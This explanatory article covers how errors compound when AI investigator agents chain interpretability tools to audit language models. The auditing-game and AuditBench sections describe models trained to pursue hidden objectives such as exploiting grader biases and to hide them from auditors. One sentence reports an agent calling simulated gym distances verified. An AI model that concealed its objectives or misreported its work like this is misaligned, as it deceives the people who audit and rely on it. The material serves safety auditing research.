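# How errors spread when AI agents chain imperfect interpretability tools

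## How an investigator agent uses interpretability tools

A large language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and transforms them layer by layer before producing words. The activations carry information about what the model is doing, but people can't read it directly from the numbers. Interpretability research tries to make sense of activations with tools that describe them in words, trace an output back to its causes inside the model, or alter the activations to see what changes.

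An investigator agent is a language model that uses these tools in place of a human researcher. It studies another model, called the target model, over many steps, choosing a tool and a query at each step. Developers want such agents mainly for auditing, which means checking whether a model has unintended goals or habits that ordinary testing misses.

Every interpretability tool is sometimes wrong. If an agent runs a tool and uses the output to decide what to ask next, an error in that output can cause errors in later steps.

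### The loop

The agent in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) follows a simple version of the loop. It runs on Claude Opus 4.1, and its job is to explain what individual components inside a model do. In each round it analyses the previous round's results, writes down three to five hypotheses that could explain them, and proposes the next experiments, with a reason for each. The run ends when the agent returns a final hypothesis and requests no further experiments. Its output is a short description of the component and a brief summary of the main evidence, so anyone who reads only the summary sees only the evidence the agent chose to include.

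Other investigators vary the details, but the parts recur: query, read, form a hypothesis, choose the next tool, report.

### What goes into each tool and what comes out

A black-box tool uses only the target's inputs and outputs. The simplest is chat, in which the agent sends a message, perhaps with a system prompt (standing instructions that precede the conversation), and reads the reply. In a variant called prefilling, the agent writes the first words of the target's reply and the target continues from there. In another, user sampling, the target generates the next message in the user's role, which its concealment training may not cover.

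White-box tools read or change the activations themselves. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that rewrites an activation $h$ as a much sparser list $z$, in which only a few entries differ from zero. *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026) gives the standard form:

$$z = \mathrm{Encoder}(h), \qquad \hat{h} = b + \sum_f z_f d_f$$

Each entry $f$ is a feature, $z_f$ is how strongly it is active, $d_f$ is its direction in activation space, and $b$ is a constant. The sum $\hat{h}$ approximates the original activation. At this stage, features are identified only by number. Usually a language model, but sometimes a person, then looks at the texts on which a feature is most active and writes a feature label describing what they have in common. So when the agent inputs text and gets back a list of active features, the labels it reads are usually another model's interpretation.

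An activation oracle takes an activation together with a question and returns an answer in words. The oracle that Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, describe is itself a language model. Its prompt contains a question and some placeholder tokens, and at each placeholder the software adds the target's activation $v$ to the oracle's own activation $h$, after scaling $v$ to the same length:

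$$h' = h + \lVert h \rVert \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

Karvonen and colleagues trained their oracles on about a million examples of three kinds: questions about a system prompt, yes-or-no questions about a text, and predictions of the words just before or after a passage. They tested the oracles on models that hint at a secret word without stating it. From the activations alone, an oracle named the word in 21% of cases, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method.

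A natural-language autoencoder (NLA) needs no question. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two models together. One writes a description of an activation; the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training reduces the squared distance between the original and the rebuilt version,

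$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \mathrm{AR}(z) \rVert^2$$

where $z$ is now the written description and AR the rebuilding model. The idea is that a text from which one can recover the activation must contain much of what the activation encodes. Their NLAs recover 60 to 80% of the variance. Nothing in the formula requires the text to be true, or even readable; the researchers keep it readable by first training both models on ordinary summaries.

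To use attribution, the agent supplies a prompt and the output words it wants to explain, and gets scores for how much each input or internal component contributed to them. In the attribution graphs that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use, the components are SAE features, and the scores come from gradients, which measure how the output would respond to a small change in each feature. A reader identifies the features by their labels, so any errors in the labels carry over to the graph.

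Steering changes the target's activation without changing the prompt. The tool adds a direction $d$ with strength $\alpha$, so that $h$ becomes $h + \alpha d$, and the target continues from there. The agent then compares the resulting text with what the target produces without steering. The direction may belong to an SAE feature, or it may be the difference between the activations on two contrasting prompts. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also made directions from text descriptions. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to end a couplet with "rabbit", they changed the rabbit in the NLA's description to a mouse, converted both descriptions back into activations, and steered with the difference. About half of the attempts succeeded, and the most common new endings were "mouse" and "house".

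### Auditing games

Nobody can grade the investigator's report on an ordinary model, because nobody knows the right answer in advance. An auditing game solves this by providing a known answer. One group trains a behaviour into a model, and investigators who do not know what it is try to find it.

*Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes a game that Samuel Marks and colleagues ran at Anthropic, and much later work builds on it. The game concerned reward models, the automatic graders that developers use to train chatbots. The researchers invented 52 biases that such graders might have, such as giving recipes higher scores for including chocolate, and taught Claude 3.5 Haiku that the biases were real. They then trained it to exploit 47 of them. The model also exploited biases it had not been trained to exploit, which is good evidence that it had learned a general aim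 of pleasing the grader. The researchers then trained it never to admit this.

Three of the four teams given the model found the objective, and the team that failed was the only one without access to the training data. On the fastest team, one researcher found it in 90 minutes by prompting the model with a sentence about an AI with potentially concerning behaviours, then searching the active SAE features until one led to the documents about grader biases. Anthropic later found that a simple search of the training data by meaning, with the same sentence as the query, worked equally well, although the SAE result had at first looked like the extraction of hidden knowledge.

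The two methods gave different results for another query, a recipe for an omelette with chocolate in it. The search returned only more recipes, while the SAE showed features about grader biases among the cooking features. By switching the grader-bias features on and off, the researchers could show that they caused the model to add chocolate. This is a fair argument that SAEs can add something. Anthropic still warns against drawing strong conclusions from the teams' relative performance, since there were only four teams and one model.

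Human teams can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer, but an agent can start fresh any number of times. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 on a variant of the same target. In a typical successful run with chat and an NLA, the agent first got the target to put chocolate in a recipe. It then ran the NLA on the reply and found text that described the behaviour as a known bias of reward models.

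### AuditBench

Testing agents on a single hidden objective gives limited support for claims about agents in general. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) uses 56 target models, all versions of Llama 3.3 70B Instruct that play a fictitious assistant named PRISM-4. Each model has one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattery, appear in almost every conversation, while others need a trigger. For example, one model gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers, and another expresses scepticism about AI regulation when specific legislation comes up.

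The researchers implanted each behaviour in two ways. Transcript distillation trains the model on 3,000 conversations that demonstrate the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. Synthetic document fine-tuning trains it on 40,000 invented documents that say PRISM-4 has the behaviour. The researchers also used two methods to train the models not to confess. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate transcripts from which a language model has removed the admissions. Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO) adds the original confessions as examples to avoid, and makes the models harder to audit. Combining 14 behaviours, two implanting methods and two kinds of concealment training gives the 56 models.

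The investigator is Claude Haiku 4.5. It can generate up to 25,000 tokens, not counting tool outputs, and must then narrow its findings to at most ten guesses. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judges whether any guess matches the planted behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues ran this 16 times for every target under each of 13 tool settings. One setting had chat alone, and the other 12 each had chat with one addition.

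| Addition to chat | What the agent supplies | What it gets back |
|---|---|---|
| Prefilling | a prompt and the reply's first words | the rest of the reply |
| User sampling | optionally, a system prompt or a conversation | a message in the user's role |
| Text completion | any string | a continuation without chat format |
| Scaffolded versions of these three | optionally, a hint in words | 20 or 100 varied inputs with the target's outputs |
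| Petri, an automated conversational tester | nothing, or the number of a transcript | 50 summaries, or one full transcript |
| Steering (honesty or prefill direction, as two settings) | a prompt | a normal and a steered reply |
| SAE | nothing | labelled features active on 50 fixed prompts |
| Logit lens | nothing | the words that a middle layer would predict on those prompts |
| Activation oracle | nothing | five descriptions per token on those prompts |

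The agent's instructions require it to keep a log with a ranked shortlist and several live hypotheses. For each promising hypothesis, it should compare the suspected trigger with a close neighbour that differs in one variable, an unrelated case and a neutral baseline. With chat alone, the agent finds the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. Extra tools do not always raise that rate, even when their output contains good evidence. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. The paper's current figures differ somewhat from those in their March 2026 blog post, which put the chat-only rate at about 37%. The figures probably changed because the researchers found a fault in the KTO training data, retrained the affected models and repeated every experiment.

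AuditBench measures how often agents miss a planted behaviour, but it barely measures how often they would report one in a model that has none. All 56 targets have a planted behaviour, the prompt tells the agent so, and the agent can make nine wrong guesses without penalty if its tenth is right. A smaller test in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) included benign models. A human working with an auditing agent identified three models trained for open sabotage and flagged neither of two benign ones.

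The other limit of AuditBench is that each run gives the agent only one tool besides chat. No agent can read a feature label, follow it up with an attribution and then steer the model, so the benchmark contains only short chains that go from one tool to conversation.

### Chains, and tools that stand side by side

When an agent chains tools, it uses one tool's output to decide what to ask of the next. Sometimes the software fixes the order. *From Input to Output* (2026) reproduces instructions for an agent that interprets single SAE features in nine steps, with later steps reading files written by earlier ones. To pass a check along the way, the best hypothesis about what activates the feature must reach an activation rate of at least 0.8, and the feature must stay inactive on at least the same share of boundary cases. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models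 with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026), the agent links the steps itself by proposing competing explanations of a feature, writing prompts to test them and refining the explanations based on the results.

A tool may also contain a small chain that the agent does not see. Before AuditBench's agent sees any SAE output, Claude Haiku 4.5 discards the features whose labels concern punctuation or syntax, then scores whether the remaining features at each position share a theme. The tool drops positions with low scores, and the agent cannot ask about any of the features or positions that were removed.

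Chaining tools can work very well. On the targets biased against AI regulation, in the version with synthetic documents and SFT, the agent found the bias in 1 of 16 runs using chat alone and in 8 when it also had the SAE. The SAE's list contained features about AI governance and regulation, so the agent asked about AI policy and found the bias. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used an NLA and then attribution to study a case where Claude Opus 4.6 answered an arithmetic problem with 491, although they had rigged its code execution tool to return 492. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 beforehand, and an attribution graph supported this.

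An agent chains tools only when it uses the output of one to decide what to ask another. AuditBench's SAE, logit lens and activation oracle all read the same 50 prompts and accept no instructions, so an agent that had all three could not use one tool's output, right or wrong, to change another's. The tools' errors might still coincide, and the agent might interpret the second output in light of the first, since agents often fixate on early ideas.

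Suppose a company has a chat model that answers questions about household money. Users complain that it talks them out of switching to better savings accounts, and an investigator agent looks into the complaints.

1. The agent runs an SAE over the conversations in question. One of the active features has the label "distrust of banks".
2. It requests an attribution for the sentence in which the model advises a user to stay put. The "distrust of banks" feature gets the highest score.
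3. It steers with that feature's direction while the model answers neutral questions about savings accounts. The replies fill with warnings about banks, and the agent records its hypothesis as confirmed.
4. It reports that the model has a hidden bias against banks.

Suppose the report is wrong, and the model learned in training to discourage people from switching any supplier, whether a bank, a phone company or a dentist, while the feature responds to warnings and small print on every subject.

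An error can enter at each step. The model that wrote the label may have seen mostly examples about banks and so made the label too narrow. The attribution may give a high score to a feature that accompanies the advice but doesn't cause it. Steering produces warnings about banks because the agent asked about banks. Questions about phone contracts would have produced warnings about phone contracts, but the agent relied on the label and didn't try them. The wrong hypothesis and the right one predict the same replies to questions about savings accounts, so the test could not distinguish them. The report can then omit any doubts recorded in the agent's log, and it will list three pieces of evidence for a bias against banks, all of which depend on one label.

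## How errors combine from one step to the next

An error in an earlier step, such as the bad label in the savings-account example, can do several distinct kinds of damage.

**A true signal is lost.** Suppose a feature for discouraging people from switching suppliers had been active in those conversations, but the software had cut it from the list before the agent saw it. The agent would not have investigated the feature, and its report would not have shown that anything was missing. *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window* (2026) describes where this can happen in an agent's harness, the software that runs the model and passes it tool results. The harness may trim a result to fit a size limit or drop older turns of the conversation. A subordinate agent may also compute something useful but not pass it to whatever writes the final verdict. These losses are systematic. For example, a rule that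 keeps only the start of each result will always lose what a tool prints last.

A false lead can replace a real one. The "distrust of banks" label was wrong, and the agent used queries on it that it could have used to ask about phone contracts.

**Counting the same label more than once makes the agent overconfident.** Suppose the agent starts out 10% sure of the bank hypothesis, and a label supporting it is four times as likely if the hypothesis is true as if it is false. Seeing the label moves the odds from 1:9 to 4:9, so the agent should now be 31% sure. If it sees the same label again in its notes and in an attribution graph, and counts it as new evidence each time, the odds become 64:9 and it is 88% sure, even though it has learned nothing more about the target.

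### Multiplying the steps

The simplest model of a chain treats each step as an independent event that either succeeds or fails. Take some invented figures. A feature label is right with probability 0.8, an attribution points to the right cause with probability 0.7, and the agent reads a steering test correctly with probability 0.75. All three steps succeed with probability

$$0.8 \times 0.7 \times 0.75 = 0.42$$

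No step fails more than 30% of the time, yet the chain as a whole fails more often than it succeeds.

Agents can also notice mistakes. If the agent catches and repairs each error with probability $r$ before the next step uses it, a step with reliability $p$ improves to

$$p + (1-p)\,r$$

With $r = 0.5$, the three steps rise to 0.9, 0.85 and 0.875, and the chain succeeds with probability of about 0.67.

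For longer chains, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, give a convenient formula. If every step has the same reliability $p$ and no error is ever repaired, $t$ steps all succeed with probability $p^t$. The chain length at which success falls to a chosen level $s$ is then

$$H_s(p) \approx \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

If each step is 90% reliable, a chain's chance of success falls below 50% at the seventh step. At 99%, this happens at the 69th step. Halving the error rate in the 90% case moves the point from the seventh step to the 14th. So if the model is right, modest gains in each tool's reliability should allow much longer chains.

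The repair formula overstates the benefit of checking because it assumes that a check never spoils a correct result. If a check does spoil a correct result with probability $b$, the step's reliability becomes $p(1-b) + (1-p)r$. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, cites a 2025 experiment in which three models tried to correct their own answers without outside feedback. GPT-3.5 was right 66% of the time and fixed 26.8% of its errors. The strongest model was right 94% of the time and fixed only 16.7%, possibly because its remaining errors were deeper. At the strongest model's rates, checking does net harm if it spoils more than about 1% of the correct answers. The models are old, but the same problem affects any accurate tool, because a check has few errors to fix and many correct answers it could spoil.

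### Where the multiplication goes wrong

Steps are rarely independent. If the figures 0.8, 0.7 and 0.75 come from testing each tool separately, the chain's true success rate could be anywhere from 0.25, if the tools never fail on the same case, to 0.70, if their failures overlap as much as possible. The product, 0.42, would be exact if each figure were the success rate given that all earlier steps had gone right, but measuring those rates requires running the tools in sequence. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) reports that in tasks where a model must keep track of a changing state, an error at one step made an error at the next more likely.

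Some errors also matter more than others. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) describes a test on written chains of reasoning whose last step stated the answer. Corrupting that step cut a model's accuracy from 0.82 to 0.29, while corrupting the step just before it gave an accuracy of 0.83. Similarly, in an audit, a wrong label on a feature does no harm if the agent never follows up on that feature.

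A wrong intermediate step can still lead to a right answer. An agent misled by "distrust of banks" might have tried a phone contract for comparison and found the general bias by luck. Multiplying the step probabilities counts that chain as a failure, so 0.42 is the probability that every step is right. The probability that the final report is right may be well above that.

### Finding two features among a thousand

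Chains often begin with a search, which has its own problem. Suppose an agent scans 1,000 labelled features, 2 of which are relevant to the behaviour it is looking for. The scan flags a relevant feature 80% of the time and an irrelevant one 2% of the time. These figures are invented too. The scan looks fairly good, since it classifies about 98% of all features correctly.

On average it flags $2 \times 0.8 = 1.6$ relevant features and $998 \times 0.02 \approx 20$ irrelevant ones. The share of good leads is

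$$\frac{1.6}{1.6 + 19.96} \approx 0.07$$

So about 7% of the agent's leads are worth following. Raising the hit rate to 100% would increase this share only to 9%, while cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.2% would increase it to about 44%. When the target is rare, the share therefore depends far more on the false-alarm rate than on the hit rate. A second test can also increase the share, by an amount that depends on whether the two tests err on the same features.

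If an agent can follow only five leads and picks them at random, it has about a one in three chance of picking a good one. Ranking the leads helps if the ranking reflects relevance, but does little if it reflects how alarming the labels sound. If the target has no hidden behaviour, the same scan still flags about 20 features, all of them false leads.

### What a later step can add

Suppose the agent doubts a label and asks another language model what the feature probably means. It gets back a fluent paragraph, but that paragraph can't contain more information about the feature than the label did, because the second model saw only the label.

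Information theory makes this exact in the data-processing inequality. Let $X$ be the fact about the target model that the agent wants to know, $R$ the first tool's report, and $S$ whatever the next step produces from $R$ alone. Then

$$X \to R \to S \quad\Rightarrow\quad I(X;S) \le I(X;R)$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the average amount by which learning one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. No amount of clever rewriting gets round this, and neither does random variation in the answers.

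A step that queries the target model again is a different matter. If it returns a new observation $Q$, the agent holds

$$I(X; R, Q) = I(X;R) + I(X;Q \mid R)$$

and the last term, what $Q$ adds once $R$ is known, is never negative. It can be zero, though. The steering test in the savings-account example did query the target, but it added nothing that could tell a bias against banks from a bias against switching.

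The inequality applies to the information in a text, which may be more than a reader gets out of it. A summary adds no information, but it can help an agent that loses track in 50 pages of tool output. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) treats a model's understanding of a long text as a degraded copy of the text. Several agents passing messages may then recover more of the text than one agent that reads it poorly, though never more than the full text contains. *PACE* (2026) adds that the inequality favours one agent over several only if both sides have the same total reasoning budget and lose no ability over long texts. Outside tools can get around the limit because they add observations that the messages lacked.

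*The Decomposition Tax* (2026) measures the accuracy lost in fixed sequences of language-model calls when only the first call reads the problem and each later call reads only the previous call's output. For comparison, the software puts the original problem back at the top of a later call's input and leaves that call's instructions unchanged. The paper reports losses of up to 40 accuracy points at handoffs between calls. For an investigator agent, the equivalent of restoring the problem would be to supply the texts that activate a feature along with its label.

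### Compounding in agents on other tasks

In the experiments described in the rest of this section, agents do sums, answer questions, write code and analyse data. None of these tasks involves interpretability, so the results are indirect evidence about investigator agents, but the experiments do test whether errors combine as the simple model predicts.

The geometric curve, $p^t$, describes how success falls with task length fairly well. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) compares it with other curves on 10,664 agent runs, and it fits best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. In the others, some models stay almost perfect up to a certain length and then fail abruptly, which is a good reason not to trust a test on short chains to predict performance on longer ones.

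Toby Ord made a similar proposal in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). If an agent runs the same risk of failing in every minute of a task (measured in the time a human would need), its success rate falls exponentially with the task's length and so has a half-life. The task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time is then about a third of the length at which it succeeds half the time. In 2026 Ord concluded instead that the risk declines as a task goes on.

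*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) objects that success rates on many different tasks can't show how risk changes within a task. If half the tasks have a high constant risk of failure and half have a low one, runs on the risky tasks tend to fail early. The runs still going are then mostly on safer tasks, so the average risk falls even though no single run became safer. Measuring that change within a task requires running the same task many times.

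A poor result after many steps is weak evidence by itself that errors compounded. *Less Is More* (2026) tests chatbots on the analysis of program code. Using Qwen 72B, an agent with tools got 25.0% of tasks right, compared with 58.3% for another approach using the same model. The paper suggests compounding as the reason and notes that 90% accuracy per step would give roughly 59% over the agent's average of 4.8 steps. But multiplication alone would produce 25% only if accuracy were about 75% per step, and nobody measured the per-step accuracy. The agent also got stuck in loops, calling tools to gather context without getting closer to an answer. The paper acknowledges that it did not isolate compounding experimentally.

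#### Errors that lead to more errors

Sinha and colleagues did isolate it. They deliberately chose a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt contains a list of five-letter words, each with a number. In every turn the model receives a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. A turn counts as correct if the model adds the right number, even to a total that was already wrong, so the score reflects only new mistakes.

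Most of the models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but the chance of an error-free run fell below 50% within 15 turns even for the best model in this test, Qwen3-32B. Its accuracy on individual turns also fell. One possible cause is the growing length of the conversation. Another is that earlier mistakes in the conversation lead the model to make similar ones.

To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the conversation history so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers was wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. With an error-free history, models of more than 200 billion parameters were still almost perfect. Their accuracy fell as the share of planted errors rose, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning, and larger model size did not prevent this drop.

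Qwen3 thinking models, which reason in writing before they answer, did not show this effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Deleting old turns from the history also helped the non-thinking models. Asking them to recheck their totals had mixed results. It helped Gemma 3 at first, but the extra text soon filled the model's context, the limited amount of text it can take in at once.

In more realistic agent tasks, the researchers read annotated failures and judged that something similar happened in roughly 20% to 48% of them, depending on the benchmark. They admit that it's hard to judge objectively which steps in such tasks are correct, so that range is much weaker evidence than the results from the sums.

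No one appears to have repeated the experiment on the frontier models of 2026. In the closest study, *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 43 problems about geometric shapes. When the conversation already contained wrong answers to the same problem, presented as the model's own, accuracy fell by 37% on average. A wrong suggestion from the user had about the same effect. All three models got worse, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, which reasons before answering.

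This need not contradict Sinha and colleagues, who ask for a new sum at each later turn, whereas Nam and colleagues repeat the same question with a wrong answer already in the text. An investigator agent that returns to its hypothesis after each experiment is probably closer to Nam and colleagues' setup.

Nam and colleagues also measured confidence in seven small models on hard multiple-choice science questions. They asked each question 50 times and calculated how spread out the answers were, on a scale from 0 (always the same choice) to 2 (all four choices equally often). For the same questions, Gemma 2 9B scored 0.86 with a clean history, 0.20 when a supplied answer appeared in the history five times, and 0 when it appeared ten times. When the supplied answer was wrong and appeared ten times, 75% to 99% of the models' wrong choices were copies of it. The researchers had picked these wrong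 answers at random from the options, so the models weren't just repeating errors they were already prone to make.

A smaller experiment separates making new errors from carrying old ones forward. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had Qwen3-8B, with thinking turned off, keep a ledger in which every line begins with a counter. Without interference, the model made no counting errors in 8,000 steps. Serval then added 10 to the counter in one line of the model's own history. In all 20 runs, the model continued counting from the wrong number and never corrected it. When a reminder of the true value preceded each later message, all 20 runs recovered within two steps. This is one small model on one artificial task, but it shows that a model that reliably avoids new errors can still carry an old one forward indefinitely. It also shows that outside information can correct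 such an error effectively when it is accurate and supplied repeatedly.

Newer models still do worse on long tasks. In *ExeWorldBench* (2026), models write code for 3D scenes in which one mechanical event has to cause the next. On one group of tasks, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 running in Claude Code scored about a fifth as high at 13 steps as on short sequences. Astra's score fell less when it ran in Codex CLI, OpenAI's own coding tool, so the surrounding software matters too. Longer scenes may also be harder in themselves, and the benchmark does not separate that effect from compounding errors.

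*LongDS-Bench* (2026) sorts failures in long data analyses by cause. Errors specific to long tasks make up 52% of failures for GPT-5.4 and 69% for Kimi-K2.6, and the most common of these is a wrong intermediate result that carries over into later turns. *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) has a model compute MD5, a standard checksum, through 196 tool calls that each depend on the ones before, and presents the outcome as evidence against the more pessimistic readings of $p^t$.

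#### Do agents repair their errors?

The simple model represents all recovery with a single number, $r$. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, traced each of 95 real failed runs back to the earliest mistake that led to its failure. Most of the runs involved teams of agents answering research questions. In the 88 runs from their main collection, the mistake typically came 18% of the way through, and the wrong result appeared much later.

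In 68 of the 95 runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, but agents acted on it in only 7. In 41 runs an agent received the evidence and never mentioned it, and in 19 an agent acknowledged it and carried on. For example, a verifier noted that the distances for some gyms were "simulated" and still reported those gyms as verified. Something flagged a problem in 29 runs, but no response fully removed the error. Typically the agents made a new plan that changed the next action but still relied on the mistaken belief.

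Claude, a language model, did the annotation behind these figures, and Wang and colleagues have no measure of how well it agrees with human annotators. In runs that already had a human label, Claude placed the error within one step of it 59% of the time. The larger problem is that the sample includes only failed runs, so by design it leaves out those in which agents repaired their errors and succeeded.

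*Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) covers successful runs instead. On 36 command-line tasks, 39% to 44% of these runs included an error that the agent noticed and fixed, so $r$ is above zero in some settings. Misleading feature labels may be harder to catch, because they don't produce an error message as a mistyped command usually does.

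#### One mistake, many readers

Except for the errors planted in conversations and ledgers, all of this evidence comes from observing errors after the fact. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, planted errors in whole systems of agents. They tested three Qwen models in six arrangements, such as a straight sequence, a debate and a vote, on questions that require combining facts from several documents. They gave the same false information either to every agent that read the shared input or to only one agent.

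The shared error lowered accuracy by an average of 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model, while the error given to a single agent lowered it by about 2 to 4. In the worst case highlighted in the paper, with the agents in a mesh, the shared error reduced accuracy from 0.38 to 0.08. The comparison matters for chains of interpretability tools because their steps often share a feature label, which the agent reads in the SAE's output, in the attribution graph and again when it chooses a steering direction.

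Yu and colleagues also tried to predict the damage to the whole system from measurements on single agents. For each agent $v$ they compared runs with and without the planted error and estimated two tables of numbers. $A_v$ describes how errors in the material sent to the agent change its input, and $M_v$ how changes in its input change its output. The predicted error in the output is

$$\hat{x}_v^{\text{out}} = M_v A_v \hat{f}_v$$

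where $\hat{f}_v$ collects the planted error and the predicted errors of the agents before it. Working through the system in order gives a prediction for the final answer. This is the multiplication from the simple model again, except that errors now have sizes and kinds, and an agent can shrink an error or enlarge it.

The predictions ranked the test conditions well by how strongly each system reacted, with an average rank correlation of 0.84, compared with 0.47 for a direct estimate from planted error to final output. They predicted the size of the reaction only slightly better than the direct estimate did, with an average error of 0.22 to 0.24 compared with 0.25 to 0.26. In principle, researchers could use the same procedure on a chain of interpretability tools by planting a wrong label and measuring how much of the error survives each step.

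## Misleading descriptions of features and activations

An investigator agent can pick up a wrong label even if nobody planted it. Every method for describing features or activations in words produces some false descriptions and some that are too vague to be useful. The false ones are rarely recognizable from their wording, because language models write them as fluently as true ones.

### How a feature gets its label

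*Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) summarises the standard procedure for labelling an SAE feature. One language model writes a label describing the texts that activate the feature. Another uses the label to predict where the feature will be active in new text, and the accuracy of those predictions is the label's score.

Labellers usually work from the passages that activate a feature most strongly, which may not resemble the other passages that activate it. In the savings-account example, the feature responded to warnings and small print on every subject. To use invented figures, suppose it is active in 1,000 passages, 300 of them about banks, and the 20 strongest are all about banks. The label "distrust of banks" describes those 20 passages accurately, but not the 700 about other subjects.

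The choice of test texts determines whether the score reveals the problem. The label scores very well on a mix of the strongest passages and random text, because the strongest passages are about banks and the random ones almost never are. But if the test samples from all 1,000 passages, the label correctly predicts activity on only 30% of them.

A label can also be too broad. Let $A$ be the passages on which the feature is active and $L$ the passages that fit the label. Then

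$$\text{recall} = \frac{|A \cap L|}{|A|}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{|A \cap L|}{|L|}$$

A narrow label has low recall, but broadening it can lower its precision. "Consumer advice" might fit all 1,000 passages that activate the feature, but if it also fits 9,000 that don't, its precision is 10%. Testing on random texts rarely reveals this, because few of them are consumer advice. The test needs near misses, such as consumer advice that contains no warning. *From Input to Output* uses boundary cases for this purpose. Readers therefore need to know which texts were in the test to interpret a label's score.

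Some features respond to several unrelated things. A short label for such a feature either names only one of the meanings or is so general that it fits everything. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026), a method for generating labels, screens these features out. A language model reads passages with the most active words marked and scores from 1 to 5 how consistent those words are in meaning or function. Under its instructions, the model should reject a feature that mixes unrelated meanings, even if the surrounding texts look alike, and be wary of labels such as "things", "terms" or "important words". The screening gives a cleaner set of labels, but an agent that runs a whole SAE will still encounter features that would fail the screening.

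A label can be right wherever the feature is active and still mislead an agent when the feature is inactive. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* lists two such problems that researchers have encountered as SAEs grow. In feature splitting, one concept breaks up into several narrower features. In feature absorption, a general feature stays inactive on some cases because a more specific feature activates instead. For example, a feature for warnings might not activate on warnings about mortgages because another feature covers those. An agent that took this inactivity to mean the text contained no warning would be wrong.

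The SAE may also lack a feature for what the agent is looking for. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave auditing agents an SAE trained only on generic text and asked them to investigate the model that exploits grader biases. The agents found features for individual biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea of grader bias itself, and the SAE did not reliably raise their success rate. In earlier work, agents had succeeded with an SAE whose training data included the invented documents about those biases. An auditor of an ordinary model can't know in advance which documents the SAE would need to be trained on.

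All of these labels describe what makes a feature active. They leave open what the feature does to the target's reply. A feature that responds to bank names might make the reply more formal, or might have no effect on it. Output-centred labels start from the other end. In the simplest version, software multiplies the feature's direction $d_f$ by $W_U$, the matrix that the target uses to convert its last activation into a score for every word in its vocabulary:

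$$\text{word scores} = W_U\, d_f$$

A language model then describes the words with the highest scores. This takes little compute but ignores how the layers between the feature and the output use it, so it works best for features near the end of the model. The alternative is to strengthen the feature while the target generates text and describe what changes. An agent investigating why the target did something needs output-centred labels, but the labels it reads usually aren't output-centred.

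### A label that researchers published

People write misleading labels too. An attention head is a component that brings information from earlier words to the current one, and its attention scores show which earlier words it draws on. In published work, researchers had labeled head 2.6 of Pythia-160M, a small open model, a "previous-token head", meaning it attends to the word (strictly, the token) just before the current one. They had studied it on sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary".

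The agent in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* did not consistently find this pattern in its experiments. The researchers then checked 150 examples from the Pile, a large collection of ordinary text, and found that the previous token received the highest attention in only 42% of them.

That is still a real tendency, because in a passage with dozens of earlier tokens, a head with no preference would attend most to the previous one much less often. The published label describes this tendency as a fixed role, perhaps because the head attends to the previous token more consistently in the original study's sentences than in other text.

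The benchmark in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* used published labels as its answer key, so an agent could lose marks for an accurate report. Agents may also have memorised such labels during training. Claude Opus 4.1, the model behind the paper's agent, showed signs of having memorised the published findings for at least one of the six tasks. A wrong label can therefore enter an investigation through the agent's training data, even if no tool produces it.

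The same system also has no way to correct a wrong description when it groups components. After the agent has described each component separately, Claude Opus 4.1 sorts the components by shared function, using the descriptions and short evidence summaries without running new experiments. A head with a wrong description is then likely to end up in the wrong group, and a reader of the group's description will not see the attention scores that could have raised doubts.

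### Activation oracles

A feature label is written once and reused, whereas an activation oracle writes a new answer to each question. To train an oracle, researchers need questions about activations with known answers. Karvonen and colleagues took some of these questions from the LatentQA dataset, which relies on instructions given earlier in a conversation. In one example, the user tells the assistant to construct a paradox involving quantum mechanics in its next response. The oracle must say how the assistant engages the user, and the correct answer mentions quantum paradoxes.

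*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) argues that LatentQA encourages false and vague answers, because the correct answer is often hard to recover from the activation. If the information isn't there, the oracle can reduce its training error only by guessing or by giving an answer so general that it is rarely wrong. Both problems occur in practice.

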